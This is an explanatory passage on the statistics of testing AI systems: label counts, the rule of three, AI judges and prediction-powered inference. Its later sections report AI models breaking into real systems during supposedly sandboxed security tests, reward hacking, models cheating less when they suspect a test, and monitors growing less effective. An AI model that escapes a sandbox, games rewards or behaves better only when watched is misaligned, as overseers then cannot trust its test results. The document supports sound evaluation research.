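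In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes objected that the original stability condition rules out arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step has to be right. The corrected definition allows such a proof, but the guaranteed reward for it can be very small. If the prover repeatedly splits the proof into two halves that must both hold, ρ is 2. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of splits. A proof of a million steps needs about 20 splits, so the guaranteed reward is about one two-millionth of the maximum reward in the last round. Detecting so small an advantage might take an enormous number of debates, each with its own human judgement.

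A true argument loses if it is unstable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider an error on the side of safety. They don't know how many important questions have stable arguments. They can prove that a stable argument exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but people may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. Irving also acknowledges that consistent human bias could break the method, and is particularly concerned about people's optimism toward new safety schemes.

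These results are mathematical, and none measures how much expert time debate saves. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the biggest empirical question is how to design a training setup that works. Barnes recommends running experiments with well-trained judges who study each case closely, and requiring debate to reach the right answer very reliably, not just more often than a baseline.

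## Checking a system trained on few labels

Reward models, active learning and AI feedback can all reduce the number of labels a project needs for training. Using them in training doesn't change the number needed for testing, which depends on how rare failures have to be and how sure the developer wants to be. In 2021, for example, a simulated robot learned to backflip from 50 labels. Showing that it falls less than once in a thousand flips would take the same number of test flips whether it had learned from 50 labels or 5,000.

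### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails on a share p of cases. The chance of seeing no failure in n random cases is (1 − p)^n. If n cases show no failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value for which such luck would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statisticians' rule of three, it takes about 30,000 judged cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Those labels cost $600 at two cents each, or $5.4 million at $180 each. At the higher price, sending only the doubtful cases to people, as Xu and colleagues did, could cut the cost of training labels from $3.6 million to about $217,000, but the test would still cost $5.4 million.

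Good policies often fail this test. A policy with a true failure rate of one in 30,000, a third of the target rate, has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs 47,000 cases in total for the same assurance.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and drawn at random from the situations the policy will face, and that raters recognise every failure. If raters miss half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

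### Looking where failures are likely

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of labels needed by testing risky cases more often than they occur. To keep the estimate correct, each result gets a weight equal to the case's probability in ordinary use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose a classifier marks 1% of cases as risky, and the developer is confident that these include at least 90% of failures. If the overall failure rate were 1 in 10,000, at least 0.9% of the marked cases would be failures. Ruling that out takes 3 / 0.009, or about 333 labels, which is 90 times fewer than the 30,000 needed without the classifier. But if the marked cases include only half of the failures, the same 333 labels only rule out an overall rate above 1.8 in 10,000. A developer who can't assume anything about the unmarked cases still has to test nearly 30,000 of them.

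A deliberate search for failures depends on a similar assumption about where they are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. The company found three in about 141,000 transcripts where it believed the model could have reached the internet. The fourth was in another set of transcripts with internet access, which the company had overlooked.

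Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a search that misses many others. Even if the four were a random sample of all incidents, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

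### Why chosen labels make a biased test

Reusing the labels from active learning as a test set gives a misleading estimate of how often the policy fails, because active learning selects cases that are hard or unusual.

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 replies, of which 1,000 are doubtful and 9,000 look easy. It gets 30% of the doubtful ones and 1% of the easy ones wrong, so its true error rate is (300 + 90) / 10,000 = 3.9%. The learner asks people to check 500 doubtful replies and 100 easy ones, and they find 150 errors among the doubtful replies and 1 among the easy ones. The raw error rate among the checked replies is 151 / 600, or 25%.

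Reweighting corrects this. Each doubtful label represents 1,000 / 500 = 2 replies, and each easy label represents 9,000 / 100 = 90. The estimate is then

(150 × 2 + 1 × 90) / 10,000 = 3.9%

The correction makes the estimate right on average but leaves it noisy. If people had happened to find two errors among the 100 easy replies, the estimate would have been 4.8%.

Reweighting works only if every reply had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Most acquisition functions take the highest-scoring replies, so the others have no chance of selection and reweighting can't correct for their absence. Choosing part of each batch at random solves this. Even then, labels used to train a model can't be used to test it. Many projects also discard comparisons that annotators find ambiguous, which biases a test in the other direction by making it too easy.

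Hard cases can even mislead developers about whether failures are becoming more or less common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took random conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to count failures. They compared this method with tests built from prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The random conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the hard prompts did so in 7, which is close to chance.

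### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

An AI judge can grade 100,000 replies for the price of a few dozen expert labels, but its average verdict may be wrong. *Prediction-powered inference* measures the judge's error on a small sample that people have also judged, and subtracts it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimate of an average:

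θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ]

Here f is the judge's verdict, 1 for an acceptable reply and 0 for an unacceptable one, and Y is the person's. The first sum covers N replies that only the judge has graded, and the second covers n replies that both have graded. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²₁/n + σ²₂/N)

where σ²₁ is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts and σ²₂ is the variance of the judge's verdicts.

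Suppose the judge accepts 67% of 100,000 replies. On another 1,000 replies, its verdicts compare with people's as follows:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 560 | 40 |
| Person rejects | 100 | 300 |

The judge accepts 660 of these and people accept 600, so the judge overestimates the acceptance rate by 6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 67% gives a corrected estimate of 61%.

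| Evidence | Estimate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 67% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 human labels alone | 60% | 3.0 |
| Both combined | 61% | 2.3 |

The AI judge's verdicts alone give a very precise estimate that is about 6 points too high. Getting a margin of error of 2.3 points from human labels alone would take about 1,730 labels. At $180 each, the extra 730 would cost about $131,000, while 101,000 AI verdicts at 6 cents each cost about $6,000.

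The method requires both samples to come from the same population of cases, but it doesn't require a good judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the confidence interval comes out too narrow if the predictor was trained on the cases people labelled for the estimate, so a reward model can't judge comparisons it was trained on.

A weak judge can also make the plain estimate worse than human labels alone. Suppose a better policy gets 900 of 1,000 replies right, and the judge wrongly rejects 80 of those and accepts 40 of the 100 bad ones. The judge agrees with people 88% of the time, but the combined estimate has a margin of error of 2.1 points, compared with 1.9 for the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the combined estimate a weight λ and the human average a weight 1 − λ, with λ chosen to suit the quality of the judge. In this example the best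 λ is about 0.38, and the 1,000 human labels then give as precise an estimate as about 1,240 would alone.

### The factor-of-two limit

Better statistics can't squeeze much more out of that judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that AI verdicts can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. So τ is at most 2, and at least half of the human labels are still necessary, however many AI verdicts the developer collects.

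For example, suppose a policy fails on 10% of cases and a judge is wrong on 10%. In a favourable case, the judge catches every failure and all its mistakes are false alarms. It then rejects 20% of the replies, and half of those are good. Here ρ² is 0.44 and τ is 1.8. If some of the mistakes are missed failures instead, the judge is even less useful.

The theorem has several conditions:

- Both the correct verdict and the judge's are yes or no. For a judge that gives probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference.
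- People label a random sample of the cases.
- The estimate is right on average and makes no assumptions about which cases the judge gets wrong.
- The judge agrees with the correct verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

The last condition fails when judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could multiply the value of the labels by up to 4. In practice, Dorner and colleagues found smaller gains on a general-knowledge test and a chatbot test. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when a leading model judged a far weaker one, and it was often well below 2.

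High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of models either. If several models get everything right that the judge gets right, plus some items the judge gets wrong, then the better a model is, the more often it disagrees with the judge. Ranking the models by the judge's verdicts would therefore reverse their true order.

When failures are rare, it is almost impossible to make the judge accurate enough to escape the limit. If a policy fails once in 10,000 cases, the judge would have to be wrong less often than that. But a much less accurate judge can still choose which cases people look at. Suppose it flags 1% of cases and catches 90% of the failures. If people label random cases, prediction-powered inference would save less than 1% of the labels. If they label only flagged cases, they need the 333 labels calculated above, a saving of 99%, as long as the judge really does catch 90%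 of failures. Dorner and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, because people no longer label a random sample.

More recent methods also gain by assuming more. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate. The basic relation is

share flagged = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where TPR is the share of failures the judge flags and FPR the share of good replies it flags. If it flags 5% of replies, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the failure rate p is 3.4%. If the FPR is really 3%, p is only 2.3%. Rates measured on an older model could save many labels on a new one, but Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge's bias can vary greatly between models.

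Correcting an AI judge for a known bias without checking against human ratings can make the judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted a judge for its preference for longer answers. The adjustment helped where length had nothing to do with quality, but it hurt on a set of human-rated summaries because the raters also preferred longer ones.

### Errors that raters share

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. If raters' errors have a correlation r with each other, the average of k raters is only as good as that of

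k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

independent ones. With r = 0.2, five raters are worth 2.8 independent raters, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than 5. Agreement between raters can't reveal the problem, because a shared mistake also counts as agreement.

Better labels help here, while more labels of the same kind help very little. A project needs the better labels for only a sample of items, because the correction for an AI judge works just as well for crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' answers replace f, and expert labels on a random subset replace Y. Dorner and colleagues point out that the factor-of-two limit then applies to the crowdworkers too.

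If the experts share the mistake, the developer needs evidence other than opinion, such as whether the patient recovered or the bridge design passed a load test. Counting words can also catch faults that individual labels miss, such as the "galactic" stories in Baldo and colleagues' experiment.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can paste a query into a chatbot and submit its answer. The label may be more accurate than the rater's own, but it no longer provides an independent check on an AI judge. Suppose that in the worked example, 30% of the 1,000 human labels are copies of the judge's verdicts. The measured bias falls from 6 points to 4.2, and the corrected estimate rises from 61% to about 63%. The margin of error also shrinks, because the raters seem to agree with the judge more often.

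Collecting more labels from the same raters would make the figure more precise without correcting it. A developer needs labels whose origin is certain, such as judgements that people make on a few hundred cases under supervision and without access to a chatbot. Queries that popular chatbots are known to answer wrongly could help identify raters who copy from them, though a rater can make the same mistake without copying.

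### Behaviour that changes after the test

A test measures one version of a policy under one set of conditions. Williams and colleagues measured how far off predictions can be when the conditions differ. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures. For a form of reward hacking that they call calculator hacking, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Their forecasts were closer than the previous model's rates for only 11 of the 20 kinds.

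Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that didn't respond as they would in real use. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A more realistic simulation would have corrected the 21-fold error, but more labels on the simulated replies wouldn't have.

Changes in what people ask for had less effect in that experiment, which used recent conversations. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not produce the same failures as current use. Fresh labels on a random sample of current behaviour help with this, but the developer has to keep buying them. Having experts judge 30,000 cases for each of four releases a year would cost $21.6 million annually.

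### Models that suspect a test

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, as Williams and colleagues note. If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, even perfect labels on its test behaviour provide little evidence about its behaviour in use.

A model can behave much better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative and chose the line because it seemed the most likely to show an effect. If a model failed five times as often in use as in tests, a test that put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1 in 10,000 would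 support a bound of only 1 in 2,000 in use.

The difference can also go the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured moved its performance in opposite directions depending on whether the stated aim was right or wrong. This may be compatible with peralice's result, since a line about measuring agent behaviour also hints at the test's aim.

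Developers can't apply a standard correction for test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own review of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

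Neither more labels nor better raters help when a model can tell that it is being tested. The developer needs to observe how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Conversations from real use come close to this, and in Williams and colleagues' simulation, models suspected a test about as rarely as they do in actual use. But failures in real use may be getting harder to catch. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internal workings, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests for known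 risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

### When to stop collecting

Projects usually decide how many training labels to collect by plotting quality against the number of labels. They can stop when the next batch would cost more than the expected improvement is worth. But they have to measure the improvement on random test cases, and small improvements are hard to detect without many test labels. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within one point takes about 6,100. With 1,000, the margin is 2.5 points, so a curve that looks flat may still be rising.

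Test labels are worth buying only while the result could change a decision. Suppose a policy will handle a million cases, each failure costs $1,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Failures at that rate would cost $100,000. Halving the bound would take another 30,000 expert labels, costing $5.4 million, which is far more than it could save. If each failure costs $1 million instead, the possible loss is $100 million, and the cost of the labels is small by comparison.

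The developer should also decide the number of test labels in advance. Someone who checks the results five times during the test, and stops as soon as a difference looks significant at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Repeating a test until the system passes also makes a false result more likely. A policy that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires no failures in 30,000 cases. If its developers keep making changes that don't help and testing again on new cases, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in fourteen attempts.
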